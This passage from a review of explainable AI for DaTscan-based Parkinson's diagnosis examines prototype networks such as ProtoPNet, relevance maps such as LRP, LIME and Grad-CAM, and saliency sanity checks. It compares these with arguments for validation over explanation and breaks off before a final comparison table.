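Researchers who favour this design think an explanation should be the calculation that produced the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argued this for ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind, in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet shows the user the same similarity scores that it adds up, so its explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. A relevance map can misrepresent what a network relied on. The review *Part-Prototypes Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) gives the same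 reason for preferring these networks in medicine, where critics have called relevance maps incorrect and incomplete.

Chen and colleagues also argue that people explain such judgements in much the same way. A birdwatcher points to a bird's head and wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical tumours.

### From patches to a score

The first layers of ProtoPNet are those of an ordinary convolutional network. These layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. ProtoPNet treats each vector as a description of one patch of the photograph. Chen and colleagues trained it on photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, of 200 bird species.

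The network also stores prototypes, ten per species, each a vector of the same length as the patch vectors. It measures the squared distance *d*² from a prototype to each of the 49 patch vectors and converts it to a similarity score:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + *ε*))

The logarithm is natural, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is highest when the two vectors are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts, so the result measures how well the prototype matches the part of the image most like it. The software also stretches the 49 scores to the size of the photograph to make a heat map of where the match is, and draws a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

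Finally, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A softmax converts the totals to probabilities. In one published example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing.

### A small example with DaTscans

A ProtoPNet might have two classes, normal and reduced, with two prototypes each. The normal prototypes are the tails of a left comma and a right comma. The reduced prototypes are the rounded rear edges of a left dot and a right dot. The new scan shows a comma with a rather short tail on the left and a plain dot on the right. With *ε* at 0.0001, the scores might be as follows.

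| Prototype | Class | *d*² to the nearest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tail | Normal | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Right tail | Normal | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Left dot edge | Reduced | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Right dot edge | Reduced | 0.1 | 2.40 |

If each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1, "normal" scores 1.39 and "reduced" scores 3.09. The softmax converts these scores into an 85% probability of "reduced".

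The doctor can see that most of the 3.09 comes from the right side. If she looks there and decides that the match is poor, she can remove the 2.40. That leaves "reduced" with 0.69 and "normal" with 1.39, so the answer changes to "normal" at 67%. An annotated exemplar of the whole scan does not allow this check.

### How the prototypes get their pictures

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes change together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss has a term that pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of its own class, and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for any other. (With those weights, the example above would come out at 93% instead of 85%.)

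At this point, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The second stage, called projection, replaces it with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to a patch of a real image, unlike the Athens centroids, which are averages. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, the network's confident correct answers stay the same.

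The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning such as "it must be this species because it doesn't look like that one", which is harder to illustrate.

Using prototypes lowered accuracy modestly at most. Depending on the convolutional network it was built on, ProtoPNet was anywhere from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes. Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the user then has three sets of prototypes to look through.

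These networks are transparent only from the patch vectors onward. The layers that produce the vectors are as opaque as those of any other network, and because each layer mixes in neighbouring pixels, a patch vector can depend on much more of the image than the box shown on the screen. The explanation accurately shows which prototypes counted and by how much, but not which features of a patch made it match a prototype.

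### DECODE-PD

The main application of this approach to Parkinson's disease so far is *DECODE-PD* (2026), a system presented at a medical imaging conference. It aligns a person's MRI, SPECT and PET (another type of nuclear scan) images, combines the features that separate networks extract from them, and classifies the result with a vision transformer and a convolutional network. A prototype layer called XProtoPNet links the classification to learned examples of Parkinson's disease.

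The name appears to refer to XProtoNet, a ProtoPNet variant that the 2024 review describes. For each prototype, XProtoNet predicts an occurrence map of where in the image that prototype is likely to appear. It then combines the patch vectors, weighting each by its value on the map, and compares the result with the prototype. The matched region can therefore take the size and shape of the sign of disease, while ProtoPNet's patches are all the same size. A penalty on large maps keeps the regions from growing too large. On a DaTscan, such a map could cover exactly the putamen.

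On PPMI data, *DECODE-PD* reached 96.1% accuracy (94.8% for early-stage disease) and an AUC of 0.985. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-patient. These results are good, but close to the 95.5% and 0.974 that Durand de Gevigney and colleagues obtained on 664 PPMI cases without prototypes, MRI or PET. The prototype layer doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy much, and adding MRI and PET doesn't seem to have raised it much. *DECODE-PD* also beat MRI-only methods by more than 10%, as one would expect of any system that includes a DaTscan.

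When Durand de Gevigney and colleagues tested on scans from two other sources, the AUC stayed high on one (0.986) but dropped to 0.926 on the other. The abstract of *DECODE-PD* doesn't mention any test outside PPMI, give the number of people, or explain how the researchers divided them between training and testing. If scans of the same person were in both sets, the network could have scored well partly by recognising people.

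It is also unclear which PET tracer *DECODE-PD* used. The Michael J. Fox Foundation's *SPECT Imaging Procedure Manual* (2025) covers a PPMI companion study that combines DaTscans with AV-133, a PET tracer that binds to a different protein in the same dopamine terminals. The abstract of *DECODE-PD* describes its PET images as metabolic, which would fit a glucose tracer better. If it did use the AV-133 scans, its PET and SPECT images showed nearly the same loss, and only people in the companion study would have had both.

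The abstract reports a "clinical review" in which the regions that matched the prototypes agreed with known Parkinson's pathology in 92% of cases. It does not identify the reviewers or give the number of cases they reviewed. This kind of agreement is easy to achieve because the striatum is both the brightest region on a DaTscan and the known site of the disease. A prototype that matches there will look right even when the network's diagnosis is wrong.

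The 92% figure would be more useful if the errors fell among the other 8% of scans, which have matches in odd places. Out of 1,000 scans, an accuracy of 96.1% leaves 39 errors, and 80 scans would have odd matches. An odd match would mean a 49% chance of error if all 39 errors were among those 80 scans, but only a 3.9% chance if the errors were spread evenly across all 1,000.

### Close vectors, different pictures

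ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to a doctor only if patches with similar vectors look similar to her, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that neither is guaranteed.

They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs and picked correctly classified pictures in which, for example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head. They then calculated noise that would weaken the match at the head and strengthen it at the belly. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. The networks still identified the right species, but matched the head prototype to the belly with very high similarity scores.

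Nobody adds such noise to hospital scans, and a scanner is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The experiment shows that two patches can look nothing alike and still have almost the same vector, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

The second experiment is closer to hospital conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all their training photographs as JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. They then gave the trained networks the same test photograph with and without compression. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores and accuracy fell sharply without compression. The networks had learned to treat compression marks as a sign of the species. The explanations still showed heads and wings and did not indicate that compression mattered.

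A network could make the same mistake if it were trained on DaTscans in which most patients were scanned on one camera and most healthy people on another. It might then match a healthy person's scan from the patients' camera to a prototype of a faded putamen because the images have similar grain. If the person's putamen is bright, the doctor will see that the patches don't look alike and reject the answer. But the match will look reasonable to her in borderline cases, where she most needs help.

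Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem minor in bird images, where anyone can tell a belly from a head, but much more serious in medical imaging.

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports a more extreme case with handwritten digits. The researchers built an accurate network with prototypes that looked like a 0 but that the network processed more like a 1. The prototype images came from a decoder, a network that turns vectors back into pictures, rather than from patches of real images, and such pictures can misrepresent what a vector does. ProtoPNet's projection step removes the need for a decoder, but the doctor still has to guess which property of the real patch matters.

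### Attempts to close the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues tried training on altered images, including ones with crafted noise. This made the matches more stable but lowered accuracy. Researchers using this method also have to guess in advance which irrelevant differences the network might pick up.

Another approach, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), adds an explanation to each prototype after ProtoPNet has learned it. The explanation could reveal a match based on the wrong property, but ProtoPNet was supposed to make such after-the-fact explanations unnecessary.

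The 2024 review describes two changes to the design. ProtoPShare merges prototypes that give similar scores across the training images, even when their vectors are far apart. The doctor then has fewer near-duplicates to read, but the remaining prototypes can still match for reasons the doctor cannot see. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score over the whole image from its highest score, so a prototype that matches everywhere, such as a piece of plain background, gets a low score.

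In *Proto-Caps*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) object that ProtoPNet identifies a region without clarifying why the prototype counts as similar to it. Their network learns separate prototypes for visual attributes that radiologists already use. For lung nodules, these include how round the nodule is, how sharp its margin is and whether it has spikes. Up to four radiologists had scored every nodule in the training data on eight such attributes. To classify a new nodule, the network finds the nearest prototype for each attribute, assigns that prototype's score to the nodule, and predicts from those prototypes how suspicious the nodule is. The doctor sees each prototype's picture with a claim she can check, such as that both nodules have a sharp margin.

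For DaTscans, the attributes might be the length of the tail, the difference between the two sides and the brightness of the background. Experts would have to score hundreds of scans first. Software can measure most of these attributes directly, so a doctor might prefer the measurements.

### What radiologists thought of the prototypes

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) questioned two experienced radiologists in some detail. Their ProtoPNet classified breast lesions as benign or cancerous on digital breast tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram made up of many slices. They had only 200 scans from 101 patients. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for benign and for cancerous lesions, was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary network.

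On a scale from 1 to 5, the radiologists first rated whether the prototypes showed anything clinically relevant, then whether 22 randomly chosen matches looked alike, and finally how much they trusted the classification of 22 randomly chosen lesions after seeing the five strongest prototypes for each.

| Question | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
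| Relevance of five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Likeness of 22 matches | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.85 |
| Trust in 22 classifications | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.55 |

The second radiologist rated no malignant prototype 3 or higher. By that standard, the second radiologist accepted 10 of the 22 matches and the first accepted 14. Even without crafted noise, then, the radiologists rejected about half of the network's matches.

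The low trust may have been justified. With an accuracy of about 70%, six or seven of the 22 classifications were probably wrong, and good explanations should have led the radiologists to distrust those. But the published averages combine right and wrong classifications, so they can't show whether this happened. The average could be 2.55 whether the two radiologists spotted most of the errors or doubted every classification equally.

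One doctor said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs she had learned to look for, but added that "the computer probably reads in a different grayscale". She may have been right, but the same reasoning could excuse any mismatch, so a doctor who relies on it can no longer treat a poor match as a warning.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), from Eindhoven University of Technology, measured how well the prototypes' regions overlapped with boxes that physicians had drawn on mammograms and pictures of polyps in the bowel. The measure, intersection over union, divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover together. The average score was 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Two boxes of equal size score 0.25 when 40% of each box overlaps the other.

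The researchers conclude that the prototypes correspond to clinically relevant regions, but acknowledge that their spatial accuracy needs work. The overlap score somewhat understates that accuracy, because a small patch entirely inside a large box also scores low. But the overlap varied so much that its standard deviation was larger than its average, so a doctor can't rely on the average for a single patient. Overlap also doesn't show why a patch matches a prototype, since a patch can lie on a polyp and match because of the lighting.

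### Is part of a striatum worth showing?

Doctors judge the two bright shapes on a DaTscan as a whole, whereas a bird's beak, wings or feet can each identify its species. The three nuclear medicine physicians who labelled the scans for *Dopamine Transporter SPECT Image Classification for Neurodegenerative Parkinsonism via Diffusion Maps* (2021) looked for symmetry, clear borders and the comma shape. A patch containing only the tail of one comma can't show symmetry, which requires comparing the two sides, or the change from a comma to a dot, which alters the outline of the whole shape.

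The typical sign of Parkinson's disease on a DaTscan is the absence of the bright tail behind the caudate. A prototype of this sign would be a patch of dim tissue, but most of the scan is dim, and ProtoPNet uses the best match from any position. To distinguish the missing tail from other dim tissue, the patch vector would have to include information about the bright caudate beside it. The match might then be sound, but the doctor would be shown a dark square without the caudate that explains the match.

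Larger patches avoid this but add less information. ProtoPNet reduces each side of an image 32-fold, from 224 pixels to 7 positions. Durand de Gevigney and colleagues cut out a box of 64 × 64 × 32 voxels around the striatum, which the same reduction would divide into four patches, roughly the front and rear halves of each side. Doctors can already get the binding ratios of the left and right caudate and putamen, four numbers that cover much the same areas. Finer patches are possible, but the putamen is only a few centimetres long and the image blurs anything smaller than 8 to 10 millimetres, so neighbouring patches would show much the same thing.

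Comparing parts of a scan still has some merit. A binding ratio is an average, and as Zhang points out, it cannot capture the tracer's distribution, which experienced readers often notice. A prototype could, for instance, show the punched-out hole that a small stroke leaves in the striatum, but the training data would have to include such scans, and the Hamburg researchers excluded them.

Comparing parts of a scan with learned examples might also help outside the striatum. Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*, searched the Hamburg scans for other brain regions that could contribute to the reading. A prototype from such a region would draw the doctor's attention to an area she normally ignores. But she has little experience of how that area should look, so she would find it hard to tell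 a real sign of disease from a shortcut the network has learned.

For most DaTscans, a whole normal scan from the same camera and a person of similar age, on the same colour scale, would show the clinician more than a set of patches, because she could compare shape, symmetry and brightness at a glance. The prototypes add a breakdown of the network's score, showing for example that the right side contributed 2.40 of the 3.09 points. A display could offer both by outlining the matched regions on whole scans and printing the scores beside them. To test whether the scores help, researchers could mix a network's errors with its correct answers, give some readers only the normal scan and others the scores as well, and count how many errors each group catches.

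## Maps of the image regions behind a DaTscan decision

Software can compute a relevance map for an existing network, whereas prototypes require a network built around them. Nazari and colleagues argue that such a map lets a physician check each patient's classification, because it shows whether the result came from the putamen or from an irrelevant region. Their software takes three seconds per patient, which is fast enough for a busy clinic, and they recommend it for routine use.

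*An Explainable Machine Learning Model for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease* (Magesh, Myloth and Tom, 2020) recounts the technique's one famous success. An image classifier seemed able to recognise horses, but relevance maps showed that it was relying mostly on a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. Maps would reveal just as easily that a DaTscan network relied on something outside the head. They would reveal a shortcut inside the striatum less easily, because a map shows which part of the image the network used but not what it detected there. For example, a map would highlight the same voxels whether the network had detected camera noise in the putamen or reduced uptake there.

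### Passing the score back through the network

Nazari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the network's winning output and passes that score back, layer by layer, until it reaches the voxels. At each step, every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₕ *z*ₕⱼ) *R*ⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ

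*R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j*, and *R*ᵢ is the relevance of neuron *i* in the layer before it. The contribution *z*ᵢⱼ is the activation *a*ᵢ of neuron *i* for this scan times the weight *w*ᵢⱼ of its connection to *j*. The sum over *h* covers every neuron that feeds *j*, so the shares add up to 1 and no relevance is lost.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, feed an output with a score of 2. A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. B has an activation of 1 and a weight of −1, so it contributes −1. A's relevance is (3 ÷ 2) × 2 = 3, and B's is (−1 ÷ 2) × 2 = −1. If A received three quarters of its input from one voxel and a quarter from another, those voxels have relevances of 2.25 and 0.75, and the total, including B's −1, is still 2.

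The researchers combined three variants of this rule, and a different combination would give a different map of the same decision. In the layers nearest the output, they added a tiny constant to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large when contributions almost cancel out. In the third and fourth convolutional layers, they divided the positive and negative contributions separately and counted the positive ones double, so A in the example would get 4 and B would get −2. Their printed formula has a plus sign where the standard rule has a minus, presumably a misprint, since the plus would triple the total relevance at each layer. In the first two convolutional layers, they divided relevance equally among the inputs, regardless of weights or brightness, to better control the map's resolution.

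### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME, the method Magesh and colleagues used, explains a decision using only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and makes many copies of the image, each with some patches covered. It runs the network on every copy and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If covering the left putamen usually lowers the probability of "normal" from 0.9 to 0.4, that patch counts as important.

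Magesh and colleagues trained their network on single slices from 642 people in PPMI, and LIME mostly outlined the putamen and caudate. They write that the outlines make it easier for non-experts to determine a diagnosis, but they did not test this with anyone. They report 95.2% accuracy on 63 test scans, but they chose the cut-off for calling a scan "Parkinson's" on those same scans. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was 92.0%.

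LIME has two weaknesses on a DaTscan. First, superpixels follow colour, so they trace the bright striatum neatly whatever the network does. The network affects only which superpixels LIME selects. Second, the typical sign of Parkinson's disease is a missing tail on the striatum. If the software covers patches with a dark colour, covering this already dark area changes almost nothing, so LIME would tend to miss the most important sign. Some of the patients' outlines were ragged. Magesh and colleagues attribute this to increased dopamine activity near the striatum in late disease, but a DaTscan shows transporters, not dopamine activity. More likely, a faded striatum stands out less from its surroundings, so the superpixels no longer follow its edge.

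Grad-CAM looks at a late convolutional layer, where each filter *k* has produced a small block of numbers *A*ₖ. It calculates how strongly the score would respond to an increase in each block, and uses the result, *α*ₖ, as a weight:

map = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ)

The software then stretches this small map over the whole scan. *Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using SPECT Image and Interpretable AI* (Pianpanit, Lolak and colleagues, 2019) tested a network whose blocks held 6 × 8 × 6 numbers, each covering a cube of brain roughly three centimetres wide. A putamen would fit into one or two of these cubes.

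### Seven missed patients with a map that didn't fit

The researchers kept 288 of the 1,296 Hamburg scans for testing. The experts had read 138 of these as reduced and 150 as normal. The network classified ten of the reduced scans as normal and two of the normal scans as reduced.

Among the scans that the network classified correctly, the putamen on the weaker side typically had positive relevance in reduced scans and negative relevance in normal ones. Nazari and colleagues noticed that seven of the ten missed scans had positive relevance there, as correctly classified reduced scans typically did. For these seven patients, the explanation did look different because the answer was wrong.

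The researchers then classified all 288 scans by the sign of the average relevance in that putamen instead of by the network's answers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Network's answer | Sign of relevance in the putamen |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced scans missed (of 138) | 10 | 3 |
| Normal scans called reduced (of 150) | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 98.7% | 96.0% |
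| Accuracy | 95.8% | 96.9% |

Replacing the network's answer with the sign would improve accuracy only slightly. The sign got three more of the 288 scans right, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. Lowering the score at which the network answers "reduced" would also result in fewer missed patients but more false alarms, and the researchers do not report whether the sign does better than this adjustment. When they retrained the network from different random starting weights, its accuracy hardly changed, but the balance between missed patients and false alarms did.

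The sign looks more useful as a warning. Based on the published figures, if the software flagged every scan that the network calls normal but whose weaker putamen has positive relevance, it would flag 11 to 13 of the network's 158 normal results. The range depends on whether the two original false alarms are among the six in the table. Seven of the flagged results would be errors, so 54% to 64% of flagged results would be wrong, compared with about 2% of unflagged normal results and 6% of all normal results.

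A clinician could act on that by rereading the scan and measuring the binding ratio of the weaker putamen. This would add little work, since a clinician who reads 300 scans a year would see about one flag a month.

The researchers found the pattern by looking at the errors in these 288 scans and then tested it on the same 288, though they used a cut-off of zero rather than tuning one. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and they acknowledge that using such maps to identify errors needs further investigation. They also do not report the network's scores for the missed scans. If those scores were close to 0.5, the doctor would have had a warning without the map. She might not have needed a warning at all, because the putamen was clearly reduced in all ten scans and a careful reader could have seen it. The flag would matter most to a reader who was inexperienced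 or had stopped looking at the scans.

The meaning of the sign also needs to be clarified before anyone displays it. The paper defines positive relevance as evidence for the network's decision. By that definition, a bright putamen should have positive relevance when the network classifies a scan as normal, but its average relevance in those scans was negative. In the published results, positive relevance seems to mean evidence for "reduced", whatever the network's decision. A doctor who followed the paper's definition would therefore read the seven warning maps as support for the wrong classification.

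### The right place and the wrong answer

Nazari and colleagues report that in Hamburg the most relevant voxel lay in or very close to the striatum in all cases, apparently including the network's twelve errors. Checking that a map highlights the right region, which is the simplest way to use one, would therefore not have caught those errors.

The average map for normal scans was almost the exact negative of the average map for reduced ones. One should expect this from a network with only two answers, because a bright putamen is the best evidence for a normal scan and a faded putamen is the best evidence for a reduced one. The researchers' software also made the weaker putamen easy to find by measuring both sides before classification and flipping the scan where necessary, so that the weaker side was always on the left.

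The colours therefore matter more than the location. If a hospital's software showed only the strength of the relevance, in shades of one colour, the seven warning maps would look much like the maps of correct answers.

The researchers based their claim that the maps are "easy to interpret" on their own inspection. They did not show the maps to other clinicians or measure whether anyone's decision changed.

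### Do the maps depend on the network?

A map can also look sensible because it mostly reproduces the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change drastically. In the second, they compared the maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

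Maps from the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, changed when parts of the network were made random, and so did Grad-CAM maps. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, produced practically the same map however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, had the same problem. Maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network.

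Two other methods were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a randomised network for that of an intact one. The change was again visible in the pattern of positive and negative values, which shifted almost as soon as the randomisation began.

Pianpanit and colleagues compared six kinds of map on DaTscans from 607 people in PPMI. For each map, they took the 1% of pixels with the highest values and measured their overlap with the striatum, using the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). The table shows their results for one of the four networks they trained, alongside results from randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on four of the methods. The test result for DeepLIFT, which compares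 the scan with a neutral reference image, comes from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019). SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the network's output among the parts of the image.

| Method | Overlap with the striatum | Does the map change when the weights are random? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 66% | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 59% | No |
| Plain gradient | 45% | Yes |
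| DeepLIFT | 37% | Yes |
| SHAP | 26% | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 1% | Yes |

The two methods that failed also produced the maps that overlapped best with the striatum. Pianpanit and colleagues still recommend guided backpropagation, along with SHAP, and suggest using this overlap to choose between networks.

Their measure also undervalues maps that show the disease. They defined the striatum as everything brighter than a fixed fraction of the maximum, 69% in patients, which excludes the part that has faded. They found that SHAP was best at highlighting where patients had lost uptake, which is what a doctor would want to see, but those areas lie largely outside the region that earned points.

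Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Each step back through the network multiplies the relevance values by a table of shares. If all the shares are positive, each step is a kind of averaging, and repeating it wipes out the differences between starting points. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly behind it and 40% to the other one. After three layers, the left neuron has 50.4% of the relevance if it all started on the left, and 49.6% if it all started on the right. The starting point represents the network's answer, so maps for opposite answers end up almost identical.

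They found this in practice with a rule that passes back only positive contributions, which other researchers have used on MRI scans in Alzheimer's disease. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly indistinguishable. The rule that counts positive contributions double, which Nazari and colleagues used in two of their layers, had the same problem. In the worst case, the last layers could only rescale the map or flip its sign.

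The Hamburg maps, with their two mirror-image averages, fit that description closely. They would look the same if the method worked perfectly, because the putamen is the best evidence for either answer. The problem may also be milder in the Hamburg network than in the deep networks that Sixt and colleagues studied, because it has only six layers before the output and the researchers used a different rule near the output. Nazari and colleagues do not report a randomisation test, which could show whether the problem affects their maps.

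Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can fail these tests because of the pictures used. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, even an untrained network responds mainly to that object, so its map matches the trained network's. They built a task in which each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was random. They still accept that nobody should explain a network with a method whose maps don't depend on it.

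Developers of layer-wise relevance propagation also replied, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They point out that a map of pure noise would get the top score on such a check, because it looks different every time. They also show that randomising only the later layers should leave part of the map unchanged. For example, if the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot make the lake relevant. They then blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. On this test, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation both did better than the plain gradient.

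These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone, but they don't help a doctor with a DaTscan. A DaTscan is the kind of image that Yona and Greenfeld warn about, with one bright object in the middle of a dim background. A map centred on the striatum could come from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or an untrained one. Their approach suggests a better test. Researchers could add a small mark near the edge of half the scans, train a network to detect it, and see whether the map moves from the striatum to the mark.

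### Maps that point outside the striatum

Nazari and colleagues separately searched the Hamburg scans for useful signal outside the striatum. They trained three networks and tested them on 300 scans, using one expert's readings as the standard. Accuracy was 97.0% for the network trained on whole scans, 95.7% for the one trained on the striatum alone and 69.3% for the one trained on scans with the striatum cut out. The first two results differ by four scans. The third is well above the 50% that guessing would give, so the rest of the brain does contain some information.

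The relevance maps of the network given scans without the striatum highlighted five regions. The researchers measured tracer uptake directly in each one. Uptake in the pons (part of the brainstem) and the upper frontal lobe did not differ significantly between normal and reduced scans, even in the training data. In two other regions, the difference was significant in the training data but not in the test data. The insula, a fold of cortex close to the putamen, was the only region where the difference was significant in both, and uptake there still distinguished normal from reduced scans only weakly, with an AUC of 0.62.

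The four unconfirmed regions may still have influenced the network's decision, because a network can use patterns that an average does not capture. But a doctor who saw the pons highlighted would have no good reason to think her patient's pons was abnormal. The tracer also binds to the serotonin transporter, which accounts for much of the signal outside the striatum, and the researchers mostly did not know who was taking antidepressants that block this transporter. The study also could not show that these regions improve the diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, because the expert had judged the scans by the striatum.

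In *Identification of latent biomarkers in brain imaging of Parkinson's disease*, Noun, Soubra and Chkeir (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a network that distinguished patients at stages 1 to 3 from healthy people with more than 97% accuracy. The maps showed "significant involvement" of regions beyond the striatum, which the researchers took as a hint of new biomarkers. Pianpanit and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM highlighted regions outside the striatum, in networks that were about 96% accurate, but they attributed this to the coarseness of the method. Measuring the tracer in the highlighted regions, as the Hamburg researchers did, would help to show whether those regions contain a biomarker or were highlighted only because the maps are coarse.

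### Attention and occlusion maps

Durand de Gevigney and colleagues use two newer kinds of map with their transformer. An attention map shows how heavily the network weighted each patch of the scan as it combined them. An occlusion map shows how much the output changes when software covers one region at a time. Both mostly highlighted the striatum, especially the putamen. The attention map was less robust than the occlusion map on at least one poor-quality scan, which is a drawback because doctors are most likely to want help with poor scans.

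Their full system also weighs the image against the patient's age and binding ratios. In all three datasets, it gave less weight to the image when its answer was wrong, so a low image weight could be another warning sign. The researchers do not report how many errors such a warning would catch, or how many correct answers it would flag. They suggest letting clinicians adjust the weight, and rightly add that the effect on accuracy would have to be measured.

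Such a warning would have to catch errors like the system's largest on one hospital's scans. The patient had a degenerative disease but normal binding ratios, and the system detected no degenerative disease. The clinician had read the scan correctly because the left putamen looked weaker than the right. An occlusion map centred on the putamen would not have revealed the mistake, since the putamen was the right place to look.

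The researchers expect their maps to build clinicians' trust, but they did not test them with clinicians. They designed the occlusion map to show the size of each change but not its direction, which discards the one feature that distinguished errors in Hamburg. Keeping the direction would be a small change to the software, and they already have 1,422 scans with clinical diagnoses to test whether it separates wrong answers from right ones.

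## Validation, measurements and uncertainty warnings as alternatives to explanation

Some researchers doubt that a doctor can use any map, prototype or similar scan to decide whether to believe a network's diagnosis of her patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make this case for medicine as a whole in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think that, for individual patients, current methods are unlikely to achieve supporters' goals of winning health workers' trust, making a network's decisions transparent and reducing bias. They would prefer thorough validation, both internal (on held-out data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from other hospitals).

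### The case for testing, and the reply

Applied to DaTscans, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A doctor can check a diagnosis with an explanation only if the explanation reflects what the network computed, and some relevance maps do not.
2. Even a faithful map shows only where the network looked. The doctor has to guess what it found there, and she will probably guess that it found what she would have looked for.
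3. She therefore becomes more confident in the network whether or not its diagnosis is right.
4. What she needs to know is how often the network is wrong on patients like hers, and testing measures that directly.
5. Hospitals and regulators should therefore insist on testing and should not make explanations a requirement.

Babic and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They call the result of the third step "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a black box better because one has seen a reason that software worked out afterwards (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

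The Hamburg maps, which highlighted the striatum even when the network was wrong, support the second step. The fourth step is weaker because a network's measured accuracy is an average over many patients. If a network is 98% accurate, the doctor still doesn't know whether her patient is among the 2% it misdiagnoses.

A test also measures accuracy only on the kinds of scan it includes. *Fully automatic categorical analysis of striatal subregions in dopamine transporter SPECT*, a Hamburg study, notes that some researchers excluded patients with strokes or other structural damage, and many others used PPMI data, which omit people whose MRI showed a significant neurological disorder. The Hamburg researchers know of no study of how such damage affects a network's answers. A doctor whose patient has had a small stroke therefore can't rely on the published accuracy figures.

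In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues revisit these criticisms and still defend explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped to develop ProtoPNet, accepts much of the criticism but argues that if explanations of black boxes are unreliable, researchers should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build models that people can follow from the start. Babic and colleagues agree in part. Where the reasons for a decision matter, they would accept a less accurate model as "the price we pay for procedural fairness", according to HealthExec.

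For DaTscans, relying on simple measurements instead of a neural network may not reduce accuracy. Durand de Gevigney and colleagues compared their full system with a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, as a network's final step does, but directly from the patient's age and measurements taken from the image. The table shows the average results over five rounds of testing.

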